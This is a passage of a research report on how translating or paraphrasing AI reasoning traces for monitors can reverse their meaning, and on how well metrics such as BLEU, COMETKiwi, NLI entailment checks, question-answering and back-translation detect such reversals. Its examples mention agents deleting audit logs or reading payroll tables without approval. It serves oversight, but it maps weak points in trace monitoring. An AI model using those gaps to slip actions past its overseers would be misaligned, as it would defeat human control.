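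On the other hand, reasoning traces probably contain more negation than the news articles used in many translation tests. Hossain and colleagues found negation in 9.6% to 20% of sentences in the WMT test sets, compared with 27% to 30% in conversation transcripts from their earlier work, and traces are probably more like conversation than news writing. If the error rate per negation is the same, a trace with twice as many negations would have about twice as many inversions.

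Negations in traces may also be harder to translate than the ones Nguyen and colleagues tested. They filtered 1,012 sentences down to 216, keeping only those with 6 to 30 English words. They excluded sentences with words such as "never" and "nothing", and sentences with verbs like "think", "believe" and "seem", where the negation often appears in one clause but applies to another. "I don't think the owner approved this" usually means "I think the owner didn't approve this", and Chinese normally uses the second form. A translator therefore often has to move the negation, and may lose it in the process. This kind of sentence is probably common in traces, because models often express doubt about what they have been told.

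Their filters also removed sentences in which it is unclear what the negation applies to. "I didn't delete the logs because the user asked me to" could mean that the logs still exist, or that the model deleted them for some other reason. The remaining sentences suited the researchers' study of how models represent negation, but a test that uses only those sentences would probably understate how often translation reverses meaning.

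Translation can also reverse a self-correction. A model reasoning in Chinese may withdraw a claim by writing 不对, "that's wrong". If the translator drops the first character, the remaining character means "right", and the model appears to confirm the claim. Later sentences may reveal the mistake, but the monitor could still be unsure which version of the claim the model finally accepted. None of these studies measured this kind of error.

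A translator that turns a hypothesis into an intention may change the monitor's verdict. A polarity test such as Nguyen and colleagues' would still count the meaning as preserved, because the sentence stays affirmative. Even an accurate inversion rate would leave out some of the errors that matter most to an overseer.

Some direct evidence suggests that informal text is harder to translate, although it comes from an older system. In Khoong and colleagues' 2019 study, 8% of all Chinese translations contained a potentially harmful error, compared with 25% for sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes and 40% for colloquial sentences. The 40% is very uncertain because there were only ten colloquial sentences. In one case, "if you pass out" became "if you pass". Khoong's later comparison again linked grammar mistakes to inaccurate translations by Google Translate. Current language models have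 trained on a lot of informal writing, so the gap has probably narrowed.

A translation can also hide a slip that a reader of the original would have corrected. One doctor in the 2019 study mistyped "low back strain" as "low back stain", and the Chinese version described a spot on the back, so a Chinese reader had no reason to think of a strain. The same could happen when a translator turns a model's clipped notes into complete sentences.

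The direction of translation also matters. Most of the hospital studies translate out of English, while an overseer will usually translate into it. Tang and colleagues' models handled negation slightly worse when translating into English than out of it, for both German and Chinese. Nguyen and colleagues' lower limit was 93% into English and 97% out of English. These differences could have several causes, but they are a reason not to apply a rate measured in one direction to the other.

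The original language probably makes a larger difference. Martos and colleagues found important errors in 92% of machine-translated Somali sections, compared with 13% of professionally translated ones. An overseer shouldn't apply the 0.1% to 1% range to a model that reasons in Somali. Even if only one in fifty of those errors were inversions, nearly 2% of these 30- to 80-word sections would contain one.

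## Whether fidelity metrics catch reversed meanings

If a translator reverses the meaning of one sentence in every few hundred, the errors are too rare for anyone to find by rereading, so an overseer will want a program to search for them. Fidelity metrics score how well a rewriting keeps the meaning of the original, but researchers built most of them to compare translation systems. A metric can rank two systems correctly over thousands of sentences even if it never detects a missing "not".

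### How the metrics compute a score

BLEU, a word-overlap metric from 2002, compares a translation with a reference, meaning a human translation of the same text. It counts how many of the translation's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the reference. The score combines the four proportions:

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

Here *p*ₙ is the share of *n*-word sequences that match. *B* is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* and *c* are the lengths of the reference and the translation in words.

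Suppose the reference sentence is "The agent should not delete the audit log before the review ends." One version drops only the "not". Another, faithful version reads, "The agent must leave the audit log intact until the review is over."

| Matches with the reference | Copy without "not" | Faithful copy |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 11 of 11 | 7 of 13 |
| Two-word sequences | 9 of 10 | 4 of 12 |
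| Three-word sequences | 7 of 9 | 1 of 11 |
| Four-word sequences | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Length factor *B* | 0.913 | 1 |
| BLEU | 74 | 0 |

Removing "not" breaks only the sequences that span the gap. The faithful copy shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so the product is zero. Many programs smooth the score to avoid this, for example by counting the missing match as half a match. The faithful copy then scores 17, still far below the reversed one. A related metric, chrF, counts matching sequences of characters instead of words. With its usual settings, the reversed copy scores about 90 and the faithful one about 47.

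BLEU and chrF compare a translation with human reference translations, which an overseer translating traces won't have. For an English paraphrase of an English trace, the original can serve as the reference. But the paraphraser is supposed to replace the original wording, so BLEU would favour one that changed too little and left hidden signals in place.

Embedding metrics represent text as vectors, or lists of numbers. A language model produces a vector for each word or sentence, and the metric computes the cosine of the angle between two of them:

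cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. BERTScore applies it word by word, matching each word of a translation with the most similar one in a reference. Sentence-embedding models such as LaBSE and BGE-M3 produce one vector for a whole sentence. They cover many languages, so they can compare a Greek sentence directly with its English original. Some accept very little text at once. In Kalogeros and colleagues' set-up, the limit was 256 tokens for LaBSE and 128 for Multilingual MPNet, so an overseer who fed in a whole trace would get a score for only its opening lines.

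Learned metrics predict the score a human rater would give. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on translations that people have rated, mostly for the WMT conferences. COMET takes the original, the translation and a reference translation as input. COMETKiwi takes only the original and the translation, which is called quality estimation. xCOMET works with or without a reference and also marks the words it classifies as errors. MetricX predicts penalty points, so a lower score is better.

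*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trains the 2025 version of MetricX. Google starts with Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and trains it first on overall ratings, most of them by non-experts, and then on a mixture of those and expert error annotations. The training data also include some artificial bad translations. The paper names several kinds, including omissions, missing punctuation and fluent but unrelated text, but does not mention translations that reverse the meaning. The expert annotations generally penalise all major errors equally, so even a perfectly trained metric would give a reversed meaning the same penalty as any other major mistranslation.

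An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess a translation. The best-known prompts are called GEMBA. With one version, the model gives a single score. Another, GEMBA-MQM, includes three worked examples and has the model list critical, major and minor errors. A program then deducts the default MQM penalty for each error.

| Metric | Compares the translation with | Works without a human reference? |
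|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF, BERTScore | Reference | No |
| COMET | Original and reference | No |
| Sentence embeddings | Original | Yes |
| COMETKiwi | Original | Yes |
| xCOMET, MetricX | Original, reference or both | Yes |
| GEMBA | Original, with or without a reference | Yes |

Newer metrics perform nearly as well without a reference translation as with one. Juraska and colleagues measured how often MetricX-25 ranked two translations of the same passage as human raters did, counting ties. It did so in 55.5% of cases with a reference and 54.8% without for English to German, 57.7% and 56.7% for Japanese to Chinese, and 69.1% and 69.3% for English to Spanish.

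The Spanish figures are less impressive than they look. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models as judges on the same WMT data. Whatever text they received for comparison, all four scored exactly 68.0% on English to Spanish, which is probably the score for calling every pair a tie.

Zhan and colleagues also found that the best input depends on the judge's size. The full DeepSeek-R1 model agreed more with human raters when given only the original (68.8% on a combined measure) than when given only a reference (65.2%). A 7-billion-parameter model did better with a reference (61.1%) than with the original (54.9%). An overseer without references should therefore avoid the smallest judges.

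### What the older tests found

A metric that ranks translations well in general may still miss reversed meanings, so researchers also test metrics on errors they plant themselves. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, were concerned about translations that reverse the sentiment of a social media post. They mention a man in the West Bank who was arrested after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

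Researchers took 100 English restaurant reviews and changed one word at a time. In a complaint that the staff were "so horrible to us", for example, they changed either "us" to "him", which kept the complaint, or "horrible" to "nice", which reversed it. The average scores for the two kinds of change differed by at most 3 points out of 100 on BLEU, BERTScore and METEOR, a word-overlap metric that accepts synonyms.

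METEOR gives less weight to function words, including "not". One machine translation turned "may God not forgive you" into "may God forgive you", and METEOR scored it 0.91 out of 1. BERTScore has trouble with opposites because words like "great" and "terrible" occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. In one published example, a translation that turned happiness into anger got a BERTScore of 0.89, while a faithful translation of a different tweet got 0.52.

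ACES, the test set of accuracy errors, is much larger, with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source sentence, a reference translation, a good translation and a translation with a particular error. Amrhein and colleagues (2022) describe several tests that resemble the changes an overseer worries about. One replaces "this freedom could end" with "this freedom will end". Another swaps the years for Oslo and Zurich in a list of a speaker's engagements.

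The next year, Amrhein and colleagues used ACES to test the metrics at WMT 2023. They reported the results as correlations. The table shows them converted to the percentage of pairs in which the good translation scored higher, with ties counted as failures.

| Metric | Omissions | Pronouns and connectives | Numbers, names, dates, units and invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71% | 48% | 29% |
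| BERTScore | 88% | 78% | 47% |
| COMETKiwi | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| MetricX-23, no reference | 84% | 86% | 80% |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4 | 64% | 54% | 65% |

GEMBA's low figures may partly reflect ties. If the judge finds no error in either translation, it gives both full marks, and the example counts as a failure. Such a tie is also a failure for an overseer, because the judge has missed the planted error.

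ACES also shows how much using a reference can hurt a metric's accuracy. In its hardest test of names and numbers, the wrong translation copies the reference except for one name or number, while the right one is worded very differently. Metrics that used a reference did much worse on this version than on an easier one in which both translations had similar wording. Metrics without a reference declined far less. In a test built from sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning, metrics with a reference scored about 53%, barely better than chance, compared with 64% for those without. COMETKiwi and its relatives are therefore the better choice for this kind of error, even when an overseer has a reference.

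### Do automatic metrics mark the same errors as people?

Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and two studies from 2026 compare newer LLM judges with professional annotators. Both use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of human-marked errors the judge also marked with the share of the judge's marks that match a human one.

Thellmann and colleagues had one linguist per language mark errors in 225 machine-translated test questions, covering nine languages. GPT-5.2 came closest to the linguists, with an average F1 of 0.55. xCOMET's largest version scored 0.28, and three other LLM judges scored between 0.13 and 0.23. GPT-5.2 found only 44% of the errors the linguists marked, and its F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 depending on the language. In spot checks, the researchers noticed that it sometimes missed subtle differences in meaning.

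The study used only one linguist per language, so it didn't measure how closely two linguists would agree. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) provides that comparison on other texts. On WMT 2023 data, agreement between human annotators had an F1 of 0.51, and agreement between the humans and four LLM judges ranged from 0.39 to 0.44. On WMT 2025 data, the figures were 0.45 between humans and about 0.3 between humans and judges. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-5.2's 0.55, because Almaghout and colleagues counted any overlap between two marks as a match, while Thellmann and colleagues required most of the shorter mark to overlap.

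The low scores understate how useful the judges are to an overseer, because much of the disagreement is about minor errors, which an overseer can mostly ignore. On the WMT 2023 data, human agreement was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. The judges reached 0.31 to 0.43 on major errors but no more than 0.17 on minor ones.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about where an error begins and ends. Thellmann and colleagues tested Mistral-Large on accuracy errors from ACES. It marked exactly the right words in 42% of cases, and this rose to 71% when a mark could include up to three extra tokens on either side. An overseer only needs the judge to identify the sentence that contains the error.

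Omissions are a more serious weakness. Agreement on them was 0.36 between two people and ranged from 0.06 to 0.30 for the four judges. A judge might therefore miss the loss of a clause such as "but the owner has not agreed".

LLM judges can also fail to follow instructions. In the WMT 2025 data, about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators followed the instruction to give these a score of zero, but LLM judges with the same instruction gave them high scores because the meaning was right. The wrong variety of Arabic would do little harm to a monitor, but an overseer who tells a judge to treat every reversed negation as critical can't assume the judge will do so.

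Zhan and colleagues found a different problem with reasoning models, which reported errors in translations that human annotators considered error-free and reasoned too much about easy cases. Training the models on artificial examples of human-style assessment cut their reasoning to about a thirty-fifth and brought their scores closer to human ones. This reduction would matter to an overseer who has to check every sentence of every trace.

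Results also vary widely with the text. Almaghout and colleagues report that the best systems at WMT 2025 scored only 9% to 13% on character-level agreement with human error marking, while a second human scored 47%. By a similar character-level measure, GPT-5.2 scored 48% on Thellmann and colleagues' test questions. An overseer can't assume either result would hold for reasoning traces.

Such a judge should also quote the faulty words instead of giving their position. Almaghout and colleagues found that at least 80% of the positions their judges gave were wrong, so they searched for the quoted text instead. That search can find the wrong passage when a phrase occurs more than once, as "I'll delete the folder" might in a reasoning trace. Juraska and colleagues found that 21% of the marked errors in one English–German dataset were not unique strings, and trained their error-marking model to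 quote some surrounding words as well.

Neither 2026 study reports how often judges noticed reversed sentences in particular. The best recent evidence on reversals comes from metrics that produce a single score.

### Planted errors, type by type

Kalogeros and colleagues published the most useful test for an overseer in August 2026. They started with 1,212 English sentences and their professional Greek translations, and made 1,850 faulty versions of the Greek, each with one error. They scored each faulty version and its correct counterpart against the English original, without a reference translation. Contrastive accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct version scores higher, so guessing would give 50%.

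Five sentence-embedding models scored between 81% and 89% overall, and COMETKiwi scored 94%. Scores differed much more between error types than between models.

| Error | Five embedding models | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 90–95% | 99% |
| Participants swapped | 69–88% | 99% |
| Omission | 81–93% | 99% |
| Modality | 79–96% | 98% |
| Antonym | 80–92% | 96% |
| Connective between clauses | 48–99% | 93% |
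| Unit or currency | 76–86% | 90% |
| Pronoun or its referent | 40–61% | 89% |
| Number | 97–99% | 89% |
| Tense or aspect | 47–71% | 83% |
| Date or time | 93–100% | 72% |

#### Negations, opposites and swapped participants

COMETKiwi ranked 149 of the 150 negation pairs correctly. With so few pairs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, but this is far better than the older metrics' record on reversed sentiment. It did equally well when the error swapped who did what to whom, which is encouraging for sentences like "I overruled the reviewer", where a swap changes only the roles of the words. Embedding models were much less reliable on these swaps, probably because a sentence vector represents the topic better than the roles.

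Antonyms were slightly harder for COMETKiwi, which failed on 6 of 150. The average difference between its scores for the correct and faulty versions was 0.040, compared with 0.105 for negation. Errors like the mistranslation of "Hold the kidney medicine" belong in this group, so they may be somewhat easier to miss than a lost "not".

COMETKiwi failed on only 3 of 150 pairs with modality errors, which change possibility, certainty, permission or obligation. These include some cases in which a translator turns a doubt into an assertion. ACES covers fewer of these errors because its modal-verb test deliberately leaves out "may" in the sense of permission, the sense that matters in a trace about what the agent is allowed to do.

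#### Tense and pronouns

Every metric in the Greek test was weak on tense. COMETKiwi ranked 26 of 150 pairs wrongly, and one embedding model did no better than guessing. In a reasoning trace, a change of tense can turn an expected approval into one already given.

A second study from August 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) planted eight kinds of error, none of them negation, in translations of ancient texts. Classical Chinese does not mark tense and often omits subjects, so a translator has to infer both, as it would with a model's terse notes.

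The researchers concluded that no metric reliably detects a wrong tense or a wrong title, such as "king" for "duke", and that some metrics score translations with missing subjects higher than correct ones. Their method does not fully support these conclusions, because they standardised each metric's score changes around that metric's own average. A negative result may therefore only mean that an error lowered the score by less than the average error did. The stated total of 1,031 error pairs also appears to include 208 that both annotators had rejected as invalid.

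Comparisons within a single metric are safer than comparisons across metrics. The researchers also made harmless changes, such as adding the Chinese characters after a person's name. COMET penalised a wrong tense (standardised effect −0.45) about as much as this addition (−0.49).

Detecting wrong pronouns depends more on the choice of metric. In the Greek test, embedding models got between 40% and 61% right, which is close to guessing for a sample of 75 pairs. Changing a pronoun leaves the topic and nearly all the words unchanged. COMETKiwi got 89% right. In the Classical Chinese test, wrong pronouns had a large effect on MetricX-24, even without a reference (1.06), a smaller effect on a GEMBA judge running on GPT-5 mini (0.53) and almost none on COMET (0.04). For an overseer whose model writes in note form, MetricX or COMETKiwi is probably a better choice than an embedding model.

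#### Numbers, dates and units

The pattern reverses for numbers and dates. All five embedding models ranked at least 96% of the number pairs and 93% of the date pairs correctly, while COMETKiwi misranked 16 of 150 number pairs and 21 of 75 date pairs. Its average difference in score on dates was only 0.0027, about a fortieth of the difference on negations. Three years earlier, ACES found that COMETKiwi did worse on numbers, names, dates and units than on pronouns. Kalogeros and colleagues suggest combining embeddings with quality estimation, and these results are the best argument for doing so. On units, COMETKiwi did better than the embedding models (90% against 76% to 86%), but there were only 50 pairs.

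COMETKiwi had the highest overall accuracy of the metrics tested but was the worst on dates, so an overseer would take a risk by choosing a metric on overall accuracy alone. Choosing an embedding model by its negation score would be just as risky. Of the five embedding models, Multilingual E5 did best on negation, at 95%, but worst on tense, and it scored only 48% on connectives such as "because" and "although", compared with 99% for LaBSE.

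#### Reversals these tests leave out

The Greek test doesn't show whether COMETKiwi would score a clumsy or freely worded but faithful translation above a polished one that reverses the meaning, because it only compares professional translations with copies that each contain one change. BLEU would get 100% on this test if it used the professional translation as its reference, since an exact copy always scores higher than an altered one. COMETKiwi never receives that translation as a reference, so its 99% on negation is much more meaningful.

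An overseer most needs a metric to rank a clumsy but faithful copy above a fluent one that reverses the meaning. Learned metrics predict human ratings that also penalise bad grammar, so in the storage-bill example they could easily score the fluent copy higher. Scoring each sentence separately would help, because the one false sentence would no longer share a score with six good ones. Even then, an overseer usually has to judge a single copy, which is harder than ranking two.

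The planted errors also leave out some changes that matter in reasoning traces, such as a hypothesis that becomes a plan or a self-correction that becomes a confirmation. The closest tests, on modality, show that COMETKiwi usually detects when "could" becomes "will" within a sentence. But a hypothetical in a trace can run for several sentences after a single "suppose", and if a translator drops that word, every later sentence may still be correct when scored alone.

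The tests are also weak evidence about paraphrases. Kalogeros and colleagues translated encyclopedic sentences of about 23 words from English, and COMETKiwi's developers trained it on translations. Its 99% on negation may not carry over to comparing an English trace with its English paraphrase. An overseer could test this with little effort by reversing meanings in paraphrases that a person has already checked, then comparing the scores of the original and altered versions.

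## Turning a score into an alarm, and checks aimed at reversals

In the Greek test, COMETKiwi scored the correct translation above the one with a negation error in 149 of 150 pairs. But an overseer has only one translation of each sentence, so to use the metric as an alarm, they have to choose a threshold and flag every translation that scores below it.

### Why a metric can rank well and flag badly

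A ranking test compares two translations of the same sentence, so a long or technical sentence lowers both scores and the comparison is still fair. A threshold has to work across different sentences, and a correct translation of a hard sentence may score lower than a translation that reverses the meaning of an easy one.

How often this happens depends on how much a reversal lowers the score and how much scores vary among correct translations. In the test by Kalogeros and colleagues, COMETKiwi's score fell by an average of 0.105 for a negation error, 0.040 for an antonym and 0.037 for a change of modality. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of correct translations follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and that a negation error always lowers the score by 0.105. The metric would then score every correct translation above the same translation with a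 negation error. But a threshold low enough to flag only 2% of correct translations would catch only 23% of the negation errors. If each antonym error lowered the score by 0.040, the same threshold would catch only 6% of them. A threshold high enough to catch 95% of the negation errors would also flag 63% of the correct translations. Kalogeros and colleagues have published their scores, so an overseer could repeat this calculation with real figures for Greek.

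*DEMETR* (2022), an older test of translation metrics, divides the drop in score for each kind of error by the drop for an empty translation. Adding a plausible word that changed the meaning gave a ratio of 0.032 to 0.12, depending on the metric. Repeating a word four times, which any reader would notice and ignore, gave 0.086 to 0.72. A threshold low enough to allow the repetition would often allow the changed meaning too. Quinjica and colleagues' result was more encouraging, since nearly all their metrics tolerated harmless changes to translations of Classical Chinese. But they compared each altered translation with the original version of the same sentence, so their result doesn't show how much scores vary between sentences.

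Garland and Berger (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*. They used translations from WMT 2023 to test how well metrics separate segments with errors from segments without. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen segment with an error scores worse than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and the invented figures above would give about 0.82 for negation errors.

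COMETKiwi's AUC was between 0.66 and 0.79 for three Chinese-to-English systems and between 0.72 and 0.81 for three English-to-German ones. No metric exceeded 0.83. The results were very similar when Garland and Berger counted segments with only a few minor errors as error-free. The AUC tended to be lower for better translation systems, so flagging errors may get harder as translation improves. Although these figures cover errors of every kind, and COMETKiwi may detect lost negations more reliably than the average error, they are far below 99%.

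A threshold chosen for one language may not work for another. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022), the best threshold for accepting a translation varied between language pairs and was negative for some. Garland and Berger suggest choosing the threshold using a sample that people have checked. The overseer sorts the sample from worst score to best and counts, at each score, how many errors a threshold there would catch, how many it would miss and how many correct segments it would flag.

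### Why most alarms are false

Reversals are rare, so even an accurate checker will mostly flag correct sentences. Suppose a translator reverses the meaning of 100 sentences in 100,000, and a checker catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It raises 95 real alarms and 1,998 false ones, for a total of 2,093. Only 4.5% are real. If *r* is the share of sentences with a reversal, *c* the share of reversals the checker catches and *f* the share of other sentences it wrongly flags, then:

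share of alarms that are real = *r* × *c* / (*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

Catching every reversal would raise the share only to 4.8%, while cutting the false-flag rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. An overseer choosing between two checkers should therefore compare how often each flags correct text, which ranking tests don't measure.

At 300 sentences per trace, 2,093 alarms come to about six per trace, so the overseer can't simply send back every trace that contains one. Checking only the sentences likely to be decisive, say 20 per trace, would cut the total to about 140 alarms. Still only 4.5% of them would be real, because reversals are no more common among those sentences than among the rest.

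A low share of real alarms is tolerable if each alarm triggers another automatic check rather than an hour of human review. Suppose a second checker with the same error rates examines the 2,093 flagged sentences and errs independently of the first. About 90 real alarms and 40 false ones would remain, so 69% would be real, but about five more reversals would be missed.

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, studied this kind of selective checking. Three language models translated 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, and stronger models scored the translations with a GEMBA prompt. In a sample of 3,000 translations, reviewing the worst-scoring 10% would have caught 81.6% of the major errors identified by a panel of models. That is useful for a scholar with limited time, but if the result carried over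 to an overseer with 100,000 sentences, the overseer would have to read 10,000 of them and would still miss nearly a fifth of the major errors.

General metrics combine many aspects of quality into one number. A check that looks only for changes of meaning may produce fewer false alarms, because it can ignore awkward wording.

### Testing entailment in both directions

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Natural language inference (NLI) models estimate whether this holds for a pair of sentences. Two sentences mean the same thing if each entails the other, so the overseer should run the NLI model in both directions, from the original to the copy and from the copy to the original.

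| Change in the copy | Original entails copy? | Copy entails original? |
|---|---|---|
| None, only new wording | Yes | Yes |
| "Has not approved" becomes "has approved" | No | No |
| The copy adds "and the owner agreed" | No | Yes |
| The copy drops "because nobody will notice" | Yes | No |
| "I will read the payroll table" becomes "I could read the payroll table" | Yes | No |

The last two changes could make a monitor clear a dangerous trace, and a test that runs only from the original to the copy would miss both.

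Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, tested detectors on paraphrases and translations. They used HalluciGen, a dataset that pairs each sentence with a good version and one containing a hallucination. They define a hallucination as anything the original does not entail, so dropping information doesn't count. For example, "it is cold" is an acceptable version of "it is cold and wet", but "it is not cold and wet" is a hallucination. The test sets contain 119 paraphrase examples each in English and Swedish, and 100 translation examples in each direction between English and French and between English and German. People wrote many of the bad versions, changing a name, a number, a tense or a negation.

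An NLI model scored an F1 of 0.90 (1 is perfect) on English paraphrases and 0.92 on Swedish ones. Its scores on translations were lower, from 0.73 for English to German to 0.88 for French to English. The best language model on English paraphrases, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, averaged 0.86 across six prompts. On translations, at least one of Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct beat the NLI model in every direction except French to English. The NLI model is far smaller than either, so using it to check every sentence of an English paraphrase may take little compute.

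The wording of the prompt greatly affected some language models' scores. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.35 on English paraphrases when asked which version was a "hallucination", with no definition, and 0.87 when asked which one supported the original. An overseer should therefore ask about support or contradiction in plain words, and test the exact prompt before relying on it.

HalluciGen provides little evidence about negation. It has 14 negation examples for English paraphrase, 12 for Swedish paraphrase, 12 for French to English, 10 for German to English and none for translation out of English. Even a detector that got all 14 English paraphrase examples right could have a true failure rate of up to about 19%. Gogoulou and colleagues found that error rates varied between types of mistake without any clear pattern.

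The test also measures ranking. If the NLI model judged that the original entailed both versions, the researchers counted the one with the lower entailment score as the model's answer. The model can therefore be marked correct even when it wrongly accepted the bad version, which an overseer checking that version alone would have seen pass.

Entailment tests on traces will probably also raise false alarms when the meaning of a sentence depends on the sentences around it. "They said no, so I'll leave it" and "Compliance refused, so I'll keep the logs" may mean the same thing in context, but neither clearly entails the other in isolation. Including the preceding sentences would help, though a model is more likely to miss one changed word in a longer passage.

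### Asking both texts the same questions

A checker can also ask questions about what happened and compare the answers from the two texts. For the storage-bill trace, the answer to "Has compliance approved this deletion?" would be "no" according to the original and "yes" according to the fluent but inverted copy.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, built a system of this kind for English speakers who need to judge a translation they can't read. GPT-4o lists the facts in the English original, and an NLI model removes any that the original contradicts. Llama-3-70B writes roughly three or four questions per passage about the remaining facts. It answers each question once from the original and once from Google Translate's rendering of the translation back into English. The score is the average similarity of the paired answers.

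The method clearly separated planted misspellings from some planted changes of meaning. Average word overlap between the answers was 0.815 when the researchers had misspelled a word or two and 0.496 when they had altered the meaning of a phrase. The method had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" to "very small". On real translation errors in biomedical texts, the averages were much closer, at 0.736 for passages whose worst error was neutral and 0.688 for those with a critical error.

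Ki and colleagues then used the scores to accept or reject each translation. AskQE agreed with decisions based on professional annotations 75.75% of the time, compared with 63.77% for xCOMET and 59.57% for MetricX. But a simpler rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, agreed 74.19% of the time. Since most passages had fewer than five questions, that rule must have accepted nearly every translation. AskQE therefore probably did only slightly better than accepting them all would have.

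Two changes would make the method better suited to finding reversals. First, the questions should have yes-or-no answers. "Compliance has not approved this deletion" and "Compliance has approved this deletion" have a word overlap of 0.91, whereas "no" and "yes" have none. Only 15.7% of AskQE's questions on its planted-error dataset asked whether something was true. Second, a single contradiction about a decisive fact should raise an alarm, because averaging it with three matching answers would hide it. This rule would have to be limited to a few selected questions, because when Ki and colleagues lowered the limit on differing answers from five to one, agreement with the professionals fell to 42.16%.

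The questions can also miss the error. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025), which tests a similar method on paragraphs, reports questions that missed the mistake, questions that repeated it as a premise, and wrong answers from the model reading the text. An overseer should generate questions from both the original and the copy, because questions based only on the original may not cover something the copy adds, such as an approval.

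### Translating back

Back-translation puts a translation back into the original language so that a checker can compare two texts in the same language. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses this method because language models compare English texts more reliably than they judge translations in languages with little training data. The drawback is that the result depends on both translations.

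| Translation | Back-translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | Keeps the meaning | Correctly cleared |
| Reverses it | Keeps the reversed meaning | Correctly flagged |
| Reverses it | Restores the original meaning | Reversal missed |
| Keeps the meaning | Reverses it | False alarm |

A back-translator can hide a translation error by writing what such a text would normally say instead of what the translation says. For example, a Chinese trace might say that approval is needed before deleting the logs, while its English translation reads "I must obtain approval after deleting the logs". A model translating the English back into Chinese may restore "before", and a comparison of the two Chinese versions would then find no difference.

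Ki and colleagues expected a good translation system to mask few errors and, at worst, to add new ones. To check, they used xCOMET to score how well each back-translation matched the faulty translation it came from. The average was 0.748, which they considered reasonable, but an average quality score doesn't measure how many of the planted errors the back-translations erased.

Training a back-translator on familiar text can make it conceal more errors. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted errors in farm machinery manuals in 24 languages, including lost negations, opposites such as "switch on" for "switch off", and obligations weakened from "must" to "should" or "may". Oksanen then trained a small model, EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, to translate manuals back into English. Training raised the model's translation-quality scores, but the trained model concealed many errors that the untrained version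 had left visible, especially weakened obligations.

Manuals are repetitive, and 69% of the text in one test manual and 42% in the other appeared word for word in the training manuals, so the model could often reproduce a familiar instruction. Reasoning traces are less repetitive, but models reuse phrases such as "I should ask the user first". If an overseer trained a back-translator on a model's past traces, the back-translator might restore refusals that the translation had lost.

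Back-translation has a more basic limitation for oversight, because it was designed for people who can read the original but not the translation. An English-speaking overseer with a Chinese trace can read only the translation, and the back-translation will be in Chinese. A program can compare the two Chinese texts, but the overseer can't check its conclusion without help.

### Comparing independent rewritings

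The overseer can have several systems translate the original and look for sentences where the translations differ, instead of translating back. If two of three English copies read "compliance has not approved this" and the third reads "compliance has approved this", the third is probably wrong. This also works for paraphrases, and the reviewer can read every version.

If three translators each reversed the meaning of 0.1% of sentences, and their errors were independent, two would reverse the same sentence only about three times in a million. A majority vote would then remove almost all reversals, compared with the roughly 0.3% of sentences that at least one translator would reverse. However, some errors come from ambiguity in the original text, so they aren't independent. If a Chinese sentence could mean either "if the user agrees" or "the user agrees", all three translators may choose the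 same wrong reading.

Metzger found that disagreement among the three Pali translations added only a secondary signal to the stronger models' scores, as did back-translation. Metzger measured disagreement by comparing embeddings, which can place two sentences close together even when they differ on who did something. Directly comparing what each version affirms and denies might work better, but Metzger did not test this.

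Disagreement between translators is useful even when none of them has made a mistake. It can show that the original is ambiguous, and the overseer can then give the monitor both readings.

### Asking a judge only about polarity

The narrowest check is to ask a language model whether a text affirms or denies a particular claim. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Terra this way to measure how often models preserve polarity.

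They also checked a version of the judge against people. For these tests, they altered the internal activations of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to make it add or remove a negation while translating. The judge, blind to which translation was normal and which was altered, classified the polarity of each and assessed whether their content was otherwise the same. Human evaluators separately assessed whether the altered version was a clean reversal, with the polarity flipped and nothing else changed.

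The judge and the humans agreed on 93.7% of 1,728 translations. In 106 of the 109 disagreements, the judge accepted a translation as a clean reversal and the humans rejected it. The judge rejected only 3 translations that the humans accepted, so it had the high detection rate an overseer wants from an alarm, finding 99.8% of the reversals that humans recognised.

The 93.7% figure is much weaker evidence about false alarms. The published figures imply that humans rejected only about 200 of the translations, and that the judge wrongly accepted 106 of those, or roughly half. We can't infer that it would flag half of all faithful translations, because some of the 106 may have had the polarity flipped but other content changed too. In those cases the judge was right about polarity and wrong about the rest. The sample was also very different from ordinary output, since nearly 90% of it consisted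 of deliberate reversals. If only one sentence in a thousand contains a reversal, how often the judge flags a faithful translation matters most, and this experiment did not measure that.

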